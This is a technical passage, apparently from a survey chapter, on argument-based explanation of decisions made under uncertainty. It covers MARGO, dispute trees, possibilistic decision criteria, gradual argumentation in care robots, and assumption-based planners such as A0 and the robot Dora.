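MARGO translates its decision problem into ABA and uses CaSAPI, an existing ABA program, to compute which arguments are acceptable. The possible decisions and the seller's possible replies become assumptions. Choosing any service other than d is a contrary of choosing d, and refusal is the contrary of acceptance.

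Conflicts between conclusions take more work, because attacks in ABA target only assumptions. Morge adds an assumption to every rule, "this rule is not deleted". If two rules have incompatible conclusions, such as cheap and expensive, using one of them deletes the other, except that a rule for a lower-ranked goal cannot delete a rule for a higher-ranked one. Known facts get the same extra assumption. The argument for fast through d then rests on four assumptions:

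- the agent chooses d
- the seller accepts
- the rule for fast is not deleted
- the fact about d's delivery time is not deleted.

The translation also gives MARGO a way to drop goals. If the assumption "not deleted" is removed for the rules about resolution, no argument can use those rules, and the goal "good" is dropped. MARGO searches a set of ABA frameworks, each keeping a different selection of the optional goals. The buyer's two optional goals give four frameworks, and each further goal doubles the number, just as each unknown fact doubles the number of completions. Morge offers a proof that the best goals the agent can reach are the same in these frameworks as with the original trees.

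In the ABA version, the seller's reply, a known delivery time and the agent's own decision are all assumptions. An explanation printed directly from it would not show that the seller's reply is the only fact the buyer does not know. MARGO avoids most of this confusion by translating the result back into premises and presumptions.

### Questions a user can ask

MARGO accepts two main queries. In the first, the user lists some goals and asks which the agent can reach and how. If the goals are cheap, fast and good, MARGO returns cheap and fast, with service d as the way to reach them. The user can compare the two lists to see that the agent conceded good, but the answer does not explain why.

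With the second query, the user names a conclusion and asks for an acceptable argument for it. For the conclusion "cheap", the premises are that the agent chooses d, that d has a low price and that the seller accepts. MARGO lists the agent's choice and the seller's acceptance separately as suppositions. (The chapter prints c instead of d here, but c is expensive.) The user can ask for further arguments or ask about a subgoal. JMARGO, a graphical version, draws the tree.

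Neither query directly answers the question "why not b?" By the chapter's definitions, a user who asked for an argument for good should receive one for choosing b. That argument would include b's high resolution and the seller's acceptance, but not the long delivery time that made the agent reject b.

Morge's documentation also describes eAuctionTool, a program built on MARGO that helps an organisation decide whether an electronic auction would suit a purchase. It is modelled on a tool from Britain's Office of Government Commerce, but users can skip questions. The program marks each criterion red, green, amber or black.

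### Lean explanations and dispute trees

MARGO's trees show how a service meets a goal, but not how it compares with the other services. Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, start from the comparison. They begin with a table of which decisions meet which goals, and define several standards for a good decision:

- A **strongly dominant** decision meets every goal.
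- A **dominant** decision meets every goal that any available decision meets.
- A **weakly dominant** decision is one for which no alternative meets all the same goals and at least one more.

Every strongly dominant decision is dominant, and every dominant decision is weakly dominant. A table may contain no strongly dominant or dominant decision, but it always contains at least one weakly dominant decision.

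Fan and Toni offer two explanations for each decision. A lean explanation gives the goals the decision meets and, for some standards, the alternatives that fail to meet them. An argumentative explanation also shows why the decision satisfies the standard, using a dispute tree in which an imaginary proponent defends the decision against an imaginary opponent.

Their main example is choosing accommodation near Imperial College London. The prices and locations below come from an earlier version of the example in *Dominant decisions by argumentation agents*, by Matt, Toni and Vaccari, where "cheap" means at most $50.

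| Accommodation | Price | Location | Cheap | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College Halls | $50 | South Kensington | yes | yes |
| John Howard Hotel | $70 | South Kensington | no | yes |
| Ritz | $200 | Piccadilly | no | no |

In the dispute tree for the halls, the proponent claims that they are strongly dominant. The opponent objects that they are not if they fail to be cheap, and the proponent replies that they are cheap. The two have the same exchange about being near. The lean explanation of why the halls are strongly dominant is that they are cheap and near. For the John Howard, the proponent can answer the objection about location but not the one about price. The lean explanation of why the hotel falls short is "cheap", the goal it does not meet.

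A dispute tree must include every argument that attacks the proponent as an objection. The tree is admissible if the proponent answers each objection without attacking an assumption the proponent also relies on. An argument is admissible exactly when it has such a tree. When several trees qualify, Fan and Toni choose one whose final replies rest on the fewest assumptions, so the proponent does not assume something that a known fact already proves. To explain why a decision falls short, they choose a tree that leaves the fewest objections unanswered.

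Fan and Toni build a separate ABA framework for each standard. For strong dominance, "the halls are strongly dominant" is an assumption, and any argument that the halls fail to meet some goal attacks it. That argument rests on a further assumption, such as "the halls are not cheap", which is defeated by the fact that they are cheap. Fan and Toni prove that a decision is strongly dominant if and only if the argument for its strong dominance is admissible. They prove matching results for dominance and weak dominance. Matt and colleagues had already proved a similar result for dominance. The dispute tree then provides the lean explanation, mostly in its last nodes.

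### What the short form leaves out

Suppose the halls are full. The John Howard is now dominant, because it is near and no available option is cheap. Its lean explanation lists the goal it meets, "near", and the goal it fails to meet, "cheap". These lists were the same when the halls were available and the hotel was not dominant, so they don't explain why the verdict changed. In the dispute tree, the proponent answers the objection about price with the missing fact, that no other available option is cheap either.

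The lean explanation omits the standard the agent applied, the objections to the decision, and why those objections fail. For weak dominance, it does include some comparisons between options. Suppose all three options are clean and the halls are no longer near. The halls and the John Howard are then both weakly dominant, and the lean explanation for the halls is that they are clean and, unlike the John Howard, cheap.

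Breaking a tie like this requires a ranking of goals. Fan and Toni rank sets of goals rather than single ones, so two minor goals can together outweigh a more important one. Among the weakly dominant decisions, they prefer one that can match any advantage of a rival with an advantage at least as important. This gives the ranking the role it lacks in MARGO's formal definition. Services b and d are both weakly dominant, because b is good and d is cheap and fast. Since fast outranks good, d is preferred without a reservation value.

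However, both kinds of explanation omit the seller's reply. Fan and Toni's table would record that d is cheap, whereas MARGO's rule gives "cheap, if the seller accepts". Because the table omits this condition, no explanation built from the table can recover it.

Missing information can also count against a decision. In these frameworks, a decision meets a goal only if the table shows that it does. Matt and colleagues add luxury to the goals, raise the limit for cheap to $70, and give the John Howard four stars. They score each option by the share of objections it can answer. The John Howard scores 1, the halls 2/3, and the Ritz 0. The Ritz gets no credit for luxury because the example doesn't include a star rating for it. The lean explanation would list luxury among the goals the Ritz fails to meet, whether the hotel lacks luxury or nobody entered its rating. The dispute tree includes "the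 Ritz does not meet luxury" as an assumption, so a reader who knows the notation can at least ask whether anyone checked it. Matt and colleagues acknowledge that they address decision-making under certainty.

### Exceptions in decision graphs

Fan and Toni can represent more of the reasoning with a decision graph, which links decisions to goals through intermediate steps. In their example, a financial adviser recommends bonds because they bring a regular income, which provides stability, and because they are diverse, which keeps the risk low. The explanation can include these steps as well as the final goals.

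The links can also be defeasible, meaning that a decision normally meets a goal unless certain conditions hold. For example, an optical satellite normally provides a sharp image unless there is cloud. In ABA, the link can carry an assumption that no exception applies, and a forecast of cloud would attack that assumption. The condition missing from the buyer's table could be restored in the same way, so that d is cheap unless the seller refuses.

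As in the case of the hospital robot's illegible roster, a buyer without a forecast will see the weather objection only if the designer has made "there will be cloud" an assumption. Otherwise, a short explanation would contain only the claim that the optical satellite provides a sharp image.

### What the researchers tested

Morge argues that the tree structure makes arguments intelligible, but reports no study in which users tried to understand them. The evidence shows that the program, MARGO, works as part of larger systems. Colleagues demonstrated agents that found services, used MARGO to select them and negotiated the terms. Researchers also used MARGO for resource allocation and conversational agents.

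Fan and Toni support their explanations with proofs and worked examples rather than a user study. They intend lean explanations for people who do not need to know how the agent chose, and argumentative ones for people who do. This division is sensible but untested. They also classify their method as post hoc, so the dispute in the tree may not have led to the decision. MARGO's arguments are more likely to be faithful, because the program uses them to make the decision.

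A useful experiment would give each person a lean explanation, a dispute tree, or MARGO's own tree for the purchase of d, then ask what the agent would do if the seller refused. This is the prediction test Langley and colleagues proposed. MARGO's tree should be included because it is the only one of the three that includes the seller's reply.

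## Explaining a choice when unknown facts are more or less plausible

MARGO does not account for how likely the seller is to accept an offer. *Using Arguments for Making Decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2004) attaches a level of certainty to each of the agent's beliefs and a level of priority to each of its goals, so an unknown fact can be more or less plausible rather than either assumed or not.

### Levels of certainty and priority

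In one example, an agent must decide whether to take an umbrella under a cloudy sky. It wants to stay dry, with the top priority of 1, and to travel light, with a lower priority σ. The agent is certain that an umbrella will keep it dry and weigh it down, and that without one it will get wet if it rains and stay dry if it doesn't. It also believes that clouds bring rain, but only with certainty λ.

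Amgoud and Prade leave σ and λ as symbols. Suppose that σ is 0.6 and λ is 0.3. A certainty of 0.3 means that the agent has some reason to expect rain, but a weaker one than for beliefs with a higher certainty. These numbers are not probabilities, so 0.3 does not mean that it rains on three cloudy days in ten. An agent that knows nothing about the weather has a certainty of 0 in both rain and no rain.

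The certainty and priority levels determine how plausible and how good each state of the world is. The possibility of a state is 1 minus the certainty of the firmest belief that the state contradicts. Rain contradicts none of the agent's beliefs, so its possibility is 1. A dry day contradicts the belief about clouds, so its possibility is 0.7. The utility of an outcome is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal that it fails to meet.

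| State | Possibility | Utility of taking the umbrella | Utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| No rain | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |

### A cautious agent and a hopeful agent

The agent can score an option in two ways. The pessimistic criterion suits a cautious agent and the optimistic criterion a hopeful one:

- **Pessimistic:** the minimum, over all states, of max(utility, 1 − possibility)
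- **Optimistic:** the maximum, over all states, of min(utility, possibility)

Under the pessimistic criterion, a bad outcome lowers an option's score unless the state that produces it is implausible. Leaving the umbrella scores max(0, 0) = 0 if it rains and max(1, 0.3) = 1 if it doesn't, so its overall score is the lower of the two, 0. Taking the umbrella scores 0.4 in both states, so the cautious agent takes it.

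Under the optimistic criterion, an option scores high if at least one of its outcomes is both good and plausible. Leaving the umbrella at home scores min(1, 0.7) = 0.7 on a dry day, while taking it scores at most 0.4, so an optimistic agent leaves it.

If every completion is either fully possible or ruled out, the pessimistic criterion judges an option by its worst remaining completion. Levels of plausibility let the agent discount far-fetched completions rather than guard against all of them equally. Unlike expected utility, the pessimistic and optimistic criteria do not average over completions. Amgoud and Prade suggest using the optimistic criterion to break ties between options that are equally good under the pessimistic one.

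### From formulas to arguments

Scores of 0.4 and 0 do little to explain a choice between two options. Amgoud and Prade (2006), in *Explaining Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty by Argumentation*, object that the formula behind such scores compresses the whole decision, so an end user cannot understand why one option is better than another. They restate both criteria as comparisons of arguments.

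An argument for an option consists of the option, some of the agent's beliefs, and the goals that the option is guaranteed to achieve if those beliefs are true. The argument is only as certain as its least certain belief. Its degree of satisfaction is 1 minus the priority of the most important goal it leaves out. The argument's strength is the smaller of its certainty and its degree of satisfaction.

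The argument for taking the umbrella is that it will keep the agent dry. This is certain, but the argument leaves out travelling light, so its strength is min(1, 0.4) = 0.4. The argument for leaving the umbrella is that the agent will travel light. This is also certain, but the argument leaves out staying dry, so its strength is min(1, 0) = 0. The pessimistic criterion gives the same scores.

If an argument for an option has certainty *a* and satisfaction *b*, the option's pessimistic score is at least the smaller of *a* and *b*. In states where the option achieves all the argument's goals, the utility is at least *b*. In states where it misses one, one of the argument's beliefs, with certainty of at least *a*, must be false, so 1 minus the state's possibility is at least *a*. Amgoud and Prade prove that the strongest argument for an option gives its exact score.

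The optimistic criterion corresponds to arguments against an option, which show that the option will defeat a goal. An objection is strong if its beliefs are certain and the goal is important, so its strength can be taken as the smaller of that certainty and that importance. An option's score is 1 minus the strength of the strongest objection to it. The objection to taking the umbrella is that it is certain to be a burden, which has strength min(1, 0.6) = 0.6 and gives a score of 0.4. The objection to leaving it is that clouds bring rain and the agent will get wet, which has strength min(0.3, 1) = 0.3 and gives a score of 0.7.

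The two agents would therefore explain themselves differently:

- **Cautious:** "I took the umbrella because it was certain to keep me dry, which matters most to me. Leaving it would only have guaranteed that I travelled light."
- **Hopeful:** "I left the umbrella because it was certain to be a burden. I might get wet without it, but clouds are only a weak reason to expect rain."

Only the hopeful agent's explanation mentions rain. The cautious agent's argument holds whatever the weather, so its explanation is the same whether its certainty of rain is 0.01 or 0.99. However, if it believed with certainty 0.5 that the day would be dry, instead of expecting rain, it would have an argument of strength 0.5 that leaving the umbrella achieves both goals. This beats 0.4, so the agent would leave the umbrella. A listener with a good weather forecast would not learn from the cautious agent's explanation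 that the forecast could change the decision.

The hospital robot faces the same choice, with the lift in place of the umbrella. The lift is certain to be on time but saves no battery. If punctuality has priority 1 and saving battery has priority 0.6, the cautious robot takes the corridor once its certainty that the door is unlocked exceeds 0.4. If saving battery has priority 0.1, the certainty must exceed 0.9. A designer who adjusts the priority of saving battery therefore also changes how much evidence the robot needs about the door. Amgoud and Prade assume that certainty and priority share one scale, which this trade-off requires. Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) developed an argument-based method that does not assume comparable scales.

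### When beliefs contradict each other

Amgoud and Prade's proofs require that the agent's beliefs be consistent with each other, and its goals likewise. Even then, the result for the hopeful agent needs correcting, because their definition, read literally, ranks an option that faces an objection above one that faces none, and overlooks a strong objection when there is also a weak one. Letting the strongest objection decide, as above, fixes this. A gap remains if an option could achieve either of two goals but never both. Neither goal is sure to fail, so there is no argument against the option, but the optimistic criterion still rates it lower.

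Contradictory beliefs are a more serious problem. Suppose the clouds suggest rain with certainty 0.9 and a forecast suggests a dry day with certainty 0.8. Rain contradicts the forecast, so its possibility is 0.2. A dry day contradicts the belief about clouds, so its possibility is 0.1. The pessimistic criterion discounts implausible states, and here every state is implausible. Both options score 0.8, even though rain is the better supported prediction and the agent's main goal is to stay dry.

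Arguments let the agent deal with the contradiction before it compares the options. Amgoud and Prade let arguments for beliefs attack arguments for decisions, and an attack fails if the attacked argument is at least as certain as its attacker. The forecast gives an argument for leaving the umbrella behind, but the argument for rain is more certain and defeats it. The argument for taking the umbrella survives, so the agent takes the umbrella.

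Amgoud and Prade's later paper, *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009), generalizes this into a two-step scheme. The agent first works out which arguments are acceptable, then uses them to compare the options by a stated principle. For example, it may choose the option with the strongest argument for it, consider only objections, or weigh arguments on both sides. The paper also separates goals from rejections, which are outcomes to avoid. There are four types of supporting argument, because an option can certainly or possibly achieve a goal, or certainly or possibly avoid a rejection.

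The two steps make a difference to the explanation. Return to a certainty of 0.3 that clouds bring rain, and let the certainty of the dry forecast vary:

| Certainty of the forecast | Argument for leaving the umbrella | Cautious agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Defeated by the argument for rain | Take it |
| 0.35 | Acceptable, but weaker than 0.4 | Take it |
| 0.5 | Acceptable, and stronger than 0.4 | Leave it |

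The agent takes the umbrella in the first two cases, but for different reasons. When the forecast has a certainty of 0.2, the agent can explain that the clouds were stronger evidence than the forecast. At 0.35, the forecast was stronger evidence, but not strong enough to justify the risk of getting wet. A forecast with a certainty above 0.4 would change the decision in either case. Someone could also argue that the umbrella is a greater nuisance than the agent assumed. That could be enough to change the decision at 0.35, but at 0.2 they would also have to discredit the argument about the clouds.

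The 2004 method for contradictory beliefs covers only the cautious agent. Amgoud's *A Unified Setting for Inference and Decision* proposes a more general framework that also does not require coherent information. The 2009 scheme is narrower in one respect, because it leaves no unknown facts to explain when an agent chooses between options with several criteria. Visser and colleagues point out that it assumes consistent, complete and fully certain knowledge for these choices.

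People may find comparisons of strongest arguments familiar. Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, note that people often decide by ranking the pros and cons and focusing on the most salient ones. But people consider pros and cons together, whereas the cautious agent above uses only arguments for each option and the hopeful agent uses only arguments against.

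### Arguments that add up

Gradual argumentation lets weaker arguments add up, whereas they make no difference when only the strongest argument determines the choice. Each argument starts with a base score between 0 and 1, which supporting arguments raise and attacking arguments lower.

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an assistive robot that tests older people for frailty. If a test goes wrong, the robot must decide whether to repeat it, and the caregiver and the person taking the test may disagree. The robot adds its own observations to their arguments.

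The robot computes an argument's final strength from its base score *b* and *E*, the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. The final strength is *b* + (1 − *b*)*h* if *E* is positive and *b* − *bh* otherwise, where *h* = *E*²/(1 + *E*²).

In one example, every base score is 0.5. The caregiver has two arguments for repeating tests: the robot sometimes measures badly, and people deserve a second chance. The argument against repeating is that the person taking the tests is short of time. Each argument supports one option and attacks the other. For repeating, *E* is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so *h* is 0.2 and the final strength is 0.6. Not repeating has a strength of 0.4, so the robot would repeat a test.

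The person then loses their balance. This observation activates and supports the argument that they may fall, raising its strength from 0.5 to 0.6. *E* for repeating is now 1 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The strength of repeating drops to 0.495, and the strength of not repeating rises to 0.505. The robot decides not to repeat the following tests.

The robot does not know whether the person will fall. A hypothetical premise would make this explicit, but the robot only has an argument about risk, which is inactive until an observation triggers it. If the robot has no sign of a risk, it reasons as if there were no risk. Another of its arguments is that the person has not reported very bad physical health, which counts against their statement that they don't feel safe. As worded, this argument would apply even if the person had skipped the question about their health.

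The same addition lets minor reasons outweigh a danger. One more argument from the caregiver with strength 0.5 would again make the robot repeat tests, despite the loss of balance. Amgoud and Prade's cautious agent would not repeat the tests if avoiding a fall had top priority and a fall was fully plausible. Civit and colleagues can make their robot more cautious by raising the base score for the risk of falling. They also suggest a safety layer to detect users who manipulate the outcome.

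### Where the scores come from

Civit and colleagues used a base score of 0.5 for almost everything, and the result depends on that choice. If the risk of falling in the example had a base score below 0.375, with everything else unchanged, the robot would have kept repeating tests.

It is also unclear what a base score measures. In another example, the caregiver doesn't want to repeat tests because too many patients are waiting, and this argument gets a score of 0.9 because the decision is important to the caregiver. When some patients cancel, the caregiver lowers the score to 0.6, and the robot switches from not repeating to repeating. The argument has become less true but is no less important. Amgoud and Prade keep certainty and priority separate, so their agent could explain which of them had changed, while an explanation based on a single base score could not.

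Civit (2026), in *Learning Preferences and Resolving Conflicts in Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, acknowledges that designers usually choose base scores by rules of thumb or take them from aggregate data, such as votes or product reviews. Designers can instead ask the user to rank the arguments. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, convert such a ranking into scores for a robot that feeds people who cannot eat on their own. The robot must choose how fast to feed the user. Eating slowly is boring and leaves less time with a visiting niece, but eating fast carries a small risk of swallowing problems.

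With all base scores at 0.5, fast feeding wins by 0.505 to 0.5. If the user ranks safety above relaxation and relaxation above enjoyment, the scores could be 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and slow feeding wins by 0.54 to 0.45. These scores reflect the user's preferences, but the ranking does not determine their exact values. The designer could also use 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, or keep the same order with almost equal scores of 0.9, 0.875 and 0.85. If the user asks why safety has a score of 0.75, the answer is partly their own ranking and partly the designer's choice of range.

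Scores can also favour one person over another. Civit and colleagues say that a caregiver's arguments about health might deserve higher scores because of the caregiver's expertise, but warn that this could put the caregiver's preferences ahead of the other person's autonomy. The person taking the test can object to this only if they can see the scores.

The frailty robot does not yet explain its choices. Civit and colleagues suggest basing explanations on how much each relation between arguments contributes to the result. In their calculation for a case with all the arguments active, the risk of falling lowers the strength of repeating by about 0.15, while the loss of balance, through its support for that risk, lowers it by only 0.01. An explanation that listed the largest contributions would probably omit the loss of balance, even though it activates the risk argument and reverses the decision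 in the worked example.

Civit plans to let users correct the scores and to test the methods with users in care settings. Before a person could question the decision in the worked example, the robot would have to give both the observation and the score: "I stopped repeating tests because you lost your balance. I gave the risk of a fall the same base score as your lack of time, and I would have continued if that score had been below 0.375." The person could then reply that they had only tripped on a mat, or the caregiver that a fall matters far more than a late appointment.

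## Planners and robots that act on an assumption

Most of the agents described so far chose between single actions. A planner has to find a sequence of actions, so it can also deal with a missing fact by adding an action that makes the fact true. A driver who does not know whether there is petrol in the tank can fill it before turning the key. Kakas, Miller and Toni use this example in *Planning with Incomplete Information* (2000) to describe a planner that builds its plans out of arguments.

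### From a weak plan to a safe plan

The goal is to have the engine running. Turning the key starts the engine if there is petrol, and filling the tank supplies petrol. The driver may fill the tank only while the engine is off, which it is at the start. The description leaves open whether there is petrol.

Let *D* be the description, *G* the goal and Δ a set of actions with times. A history settles every fact at every moment. Δ is a safe plan if *D* and Δ are consistent and together guarantee *G* and the preconditions of every action. Δ is a weak plan if *G* and the preconditions hold in at least one history that fits *D* and Δ, so every safe plan is also a weak plan. "Turn the key" is only a weak plan because it depends on the hypothetical premise that there is petrol. "Fill the tank, then turn the key" is a safe plan.

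An argument about the future uses three kinds of step: an earlier action made a fact true or false, a fact persists from an earlier time, or the planner assumes it. The effects of later actions outrank those of earlier ones, and any effect outranks an assumption. Kakas and colleagues had already proved that each maximal admissible set of such arguments matches one history, so a weak plan supports the goal credulously and a safe plan supports it sceptically.

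The planner works in four steps:

1. **Reason backwards from the goal to find actions and arguments that lead to it.** The engine will be running if the driver turns the key, assuming that there is petrol.
2. **Extend the arguments until they are admissible and every precondition holds.** The only attack is the opposite assumption, that the tank is empty. The argument attacks that assumption back, so "turn the key" is a weak plan.
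3. **Check whether every assumption holds sceptically.** If it does, the plan is safe and the planner stops. Here the tank could be empty, so the planner continues.
4. **Look for every argument that the goal will fail, and add actions until none of these arguments can be part of an admissible set.** The arguments for the goal must remain admissible.

In step 4, the argument that the plan will fail starts with the assumption that the engine will not be running. The counterargument is that turning the key will start it, and the objection to this is that the tank is empty. The planner then adds "fill the tank" before "turn the key". Since an effect outranks an assumption, the objection no longer holds, and the plan is safe.

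This procedure could supply good explanations because every action the planner adds in step 4 is a reply to an objection. The answer to "why did you fill the tank?" is that the tank might have been empty, in which case the engine would not have started. But the planner returns only the actions, not the objections. Kakas and colleagues were still working on an implementation and reported no experiments.

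Sometimes no action can supply the missing fact. In another of their examples, vaccine A protects people with blood type O and vaccine B protects everyone else, but the planner has no information about the patient's blood type. Giving only vaccine A is a weak plan. One objection is that the patient may not be type O, so the planner adds vaccine B. An argument that the new plan fails must assume that the patient is type O for one injection and not for the other. No action changes a blood type, so these assumptions contradict each other, and giving both vaccines is a safe plan.

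Calling a plan "safe" here means only that the goal follows from the description. If the designer has not described side effects, a plan with two injections counts as safe even when the combination is dangerous. A blood test would make one of the injections unnecessary, but Kakas and colleagues left sensing for future work.

Their planner can also use observations made after the start. Suppose that a bite infects only people with blood type A and that exposure infects only people who are weak. If a patient has been bitten and exposed and then falls ill, at least one of the two conditions must apply. The planner can give a vaccine for each without knowing which condition it is. (The paper's formal description omits the bite and the exposure. Without them it contradicts itself, because nothing could have caused the infection.)

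In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Pellier and Fiorino (2004) let an agent base a plan on an assumption that another agent can then make true. In their example, a taxi agent has to take Fred from downtown to the park but has no fuel. An ordinary planner would report failure, but this agent proposes the trip on the assumption that the taxi has fuel, and a second agent offers to supply it. The second agent then objects that somebody has to pay for the ride, and a third offers the money. The agents accept the plan only once no assumptions remain.

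In this system, an agent can assume something it knows to be false, such as that the taxi has fuel. The assumption is a request to the other agents to make it true. The office agent could act on "my task is urgent" without checking it, but here the plan cannot go ahead until somebody has dealt with the assumption.

### When nobody can settle the fact

A commuter planning the trip home does not know whether the subway is running and cannot find out. A conformant plan is one sequence of actions that can be carried out and reaches the goal in every completion. When the missing facts concern the starting state, as they do here, a conformant plan is the same as a safe plan. The commuter's only conformant plan is to walk all the way.

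In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2013), Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith use this example to motivate a different kind of plan, in which the commuter assumes the subway is running, walks to the station, takes the subway and walks home from the other end.

Other problems have no conformant plan. In one of their test problems, the planner must store crates in depots that may be unavailable. No sequence of actions works in the completion where all four depots are unavailable. If the planner may assume that a particular depot is available, it can store the crates there. For the smallest problem of this kind that they report, their planner, A0, found a nine-step plan with a single assumption.

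An assumption-based plan consists of a sequence of actions and a list of what the planner assumes at each moment. The actions must lead to the goal in every completion of the missing information that agrees with all the assumptions, and at least one such completion must exist. The second condition prevents the planner from "solving" a problem by assuming something impossible.

The list links each assumption to the moment when the plan depends on it. The subway has to be running when the commuter boards, so a commuter who finds the station closed knows at once that the plan has failed. A planner can instead work backwards through the actions to convert the whole list into one condition on the starting state, but that condition can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. It would also be a worse explanation, because it would no longer show the commuter what to check and when.

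### Which assumptions the planner may make

The designer lists the facts that the planner may assume. Without such a limit, the planner could assume that it had already reached the goal. If the designer gives no list, A0 may assume any fact that the goal does not mention.

Some permitted assumptions are more reasonable than others. On a rainy day, the commuter has more reason to assume that the subway is running than that the road is dry enough to cycle. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues therefore give each assumption a cost, which the planner adds to the costs of the actions. As an invented example, suppose that walking home costs 10 and taking the subway costs 3. The planner chooses the subway if the assumption that it is running costs less than 7.

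They do not work out how an expert should set these costs. The finished plan also lists the assumption without its cost. A reader can't tell whether the designer thought the subway was almost certainly running, or whether the planner accepted a doubtful assumption because the walk was so long.

### Turning the problem into an ordinary one

An ordinary planner needs a complete description of the starting state. A0 avoids this requirement by using an existing method for conformant planning to rewrite the problem in terms of what is known. In the vaccine problem, the rewritten version tracks two facts separately, "protected if type O" and "protected if not type O". Vaccine A achieves the first and vaccine B the second. Once both are true, a bookkeeping action combines them into "protected".

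A0 adds another kind of action, "assume type O", which has no effect on the patient but rules out the other case, so vaccine A is enough. If an assumption contradicts the planner's existing knowledge, a flag switches off, and the planner can't reach the goal unless the flag is on. An ordinary planner can then search for a mixture of real actions and assumptions, and A0 translates the result back into a plan with its list of assumptions. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues prove that whatever the ordinary planner finds this way is a genuine assumption-based plan.

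A simpler method would be to assume a value for every unknown fact at the start and plan from there, but this often produces assumptions that the plan does not need. On one delivery problem, the simpler method made 92 assumptions and A0 made two. Someone can check two assumptions before the trucks leave, but the important ones would be hard to find in a list of 92.

A0 was not always faster than the simple method. It solved one storage problem in under 2 seconds, compared with 125 for the simple method, but took 37 seconds on a problem with locks and keys that the simple method solved in 0.04. On a slightly larger version of that problem, A0 could not complete the translation.

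Davis-Mendelow and colleagues also varied the cost of assumptions. With one of the two cost-based planners they tried, Metric-FF, this made no difference to the number of assumptions in any problem they report. With the other, LAMA, it sometimes made a large one. These are four of the clearest cases:

| Problem | An assumption costs ten times as much as an action | An assumption costs a tenth as much |
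|---|---|---|
| Collecting coins, small | 12 steps, no assumptions | 5 steps, 3 assumptions |
| Collecting coins, larger | 31 steps, no assumptions | 8 steps, 5 assumptions |
| Storing crates, small | 9 steps, 1 assumption | 7 steps, 2 assumptions |
| Storing crates, larger | 13 steps, 1 assumption | 9 steps, 3 assumptions |

In the coin problems, the planner is not told where the coins are or which floor the lift is on. Collecting the coins takes 31 steps if the plan has to work wherever they are, and eight if the planner guesses. A supervisor would want to see this kind of comparison before approving a plan, and A0 could produce it by running twice. The experiments measured time, plan length and the number of assumptions, but not how often the assumptions would be true or whether people would find them reasonable.

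The plan also has no next step for a commuter who finds the subway closed. Romero, Schaub and Son note in *Generalized Answer Set Planning with Incomplete Information* that researchers often combine methods like these with sensing actions, which let an agent check its surroundings before it continues. A robot can use sensing actions and make a new plan if its assumption was wrong.

### A robot that assumes a room exists

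Dora is a mobile robot that can look for an object in a building it has never seen. *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds* (Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, 2017) describes how it plans a search before it knows what rooms there are. In the main example, someone switches Dora on in an office and asks it to find a copy of *AI Magazine*.

Dora's knowledge has three layers:

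- **Instance knowledge** is about this particular building. It is a map of places, rooms and objects, with a probability for each uncertain fact.
- **Default knowledge** is general. It includes the probability that a meeting room contains a magazine, which is 0.8, and the normal effects of Dora's actions.
- **Diagnostic knowledge** covers what can go wrong, for example that a person may be blocking the way or that an object may be inside a container. Dora uses it only after a failure, because it would make everyday planning too slow.

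The planner also distinguishes between beliefs based on what Dora has seen and assumptions. K(*v*) means that Dora knows the value of *v*, and A(*v*, *x*) means that the planner has assumed that the value of *v* is *x*. Dora always learns which room is on the other side of an opening by moving through it. Searching a room tells Dora where the magazine is only if the magazine is in that room, so the planner may rely on this result only if it has first assumed that the magazine is there. Otherwise, a plan to search any room would count as a plan that finds the magazine.

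If an action has an uncertain precondition, the planner has to assume a favourable value and make sure that Dora will know the actual value by the time it acts. The commuter's plan had no such requirement. If the hospital robot planned this way, it could set off for the corridor assuming the door was unlocked, but its plan would have to include finding out before it went through.

In the magazine search, the planner assumes that an unexplored opening leads to a meeting room (probability 0.30) and that the meeting room contains a magazine (probability 0.80). Dora will then go through the opening (cost 2), work out where to look from (cost 5), and search (cost 200). The plan succeeds if both assumptions are true, which has a probability *p* of about 0.24.

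The planner minimises the total cost of the actions plus (1 − *p*)*R*, where *R* is the reward for achieving the goal. An unlikely assumption therefore increases this sum, and increases it more when the task is more important. Dora could also assume that it is already in a meeting room. This has a probability of 0.24, so the chance of finding a magazine there would be 0.24 × 0.80, or about 0.19. Going through the opening adds a cost of 2 for moving but has a higher chance of success, so it is the better plan if *R* is more than about 40.

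The planner's list of assumptions and actions is already close to an argument: "I am going through this opening because it may lead to a meeting room, and meeting rooms usually contain magazines." This explanation would be faithful because the planner used these assumptions to choose the route. It would leave out the alternative of searching the present room and the reward that makes the longer trip worthwhile.

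If the opening leads somewhere else, Dora updates its map and plans again. Once it reaches a room worth searching, it switches to a second planner that accounts for the chance that the camera will miss an object.

### Explaining a failure is a different task

When no remaining plan is likely enough to succeed, Dora declares failure and tries to explain it by finding a state of the world that would account for what it saw. Explaining in this way why it did not find the magazine differs from explaining why it searched the meeting room, which means giving the reasons for a decision. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues also intended their method for both kinds of explanation, since a planner can assume that the subway is running in order to reach a goal, or that a part is broken in order to account for a machine's behaviour.

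The two kinds of explanation have to meet different standards. "I searched there because I assumed that the magazine was there" explains the decision well even if the assumption was false. "The magazine is inside a cupboard" explains the failure well only if it is true, and it can do so even though Dora never considered cupboards when it planned the search.

Dora finds the second kind by planning again. It keeps the actions it carried out, in the same order, and looks for assumptions to put before them so that a simulated replay produces the observations it made. It only has to explain surprises that disrupt the plan, so an unexpected box of cornflakes in the office doesn't need an explanation if Dora is looking for a magazine.

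Hanheide and colleagues require Dora, when it explains a failure, to commit to a definite value for each initially unknown fact on which the results of its actions depended, such as the position of the magazine. The original plan should have succeeded if, as it assumed, the magazine was in the meeting room. Without the requirement, Dora could withdraw that assumption, success would no longer follow in the replay, and the failure would seem to be explained. But Dora's ignorance of the magazine's position is not the reason it failed to see the magazine.

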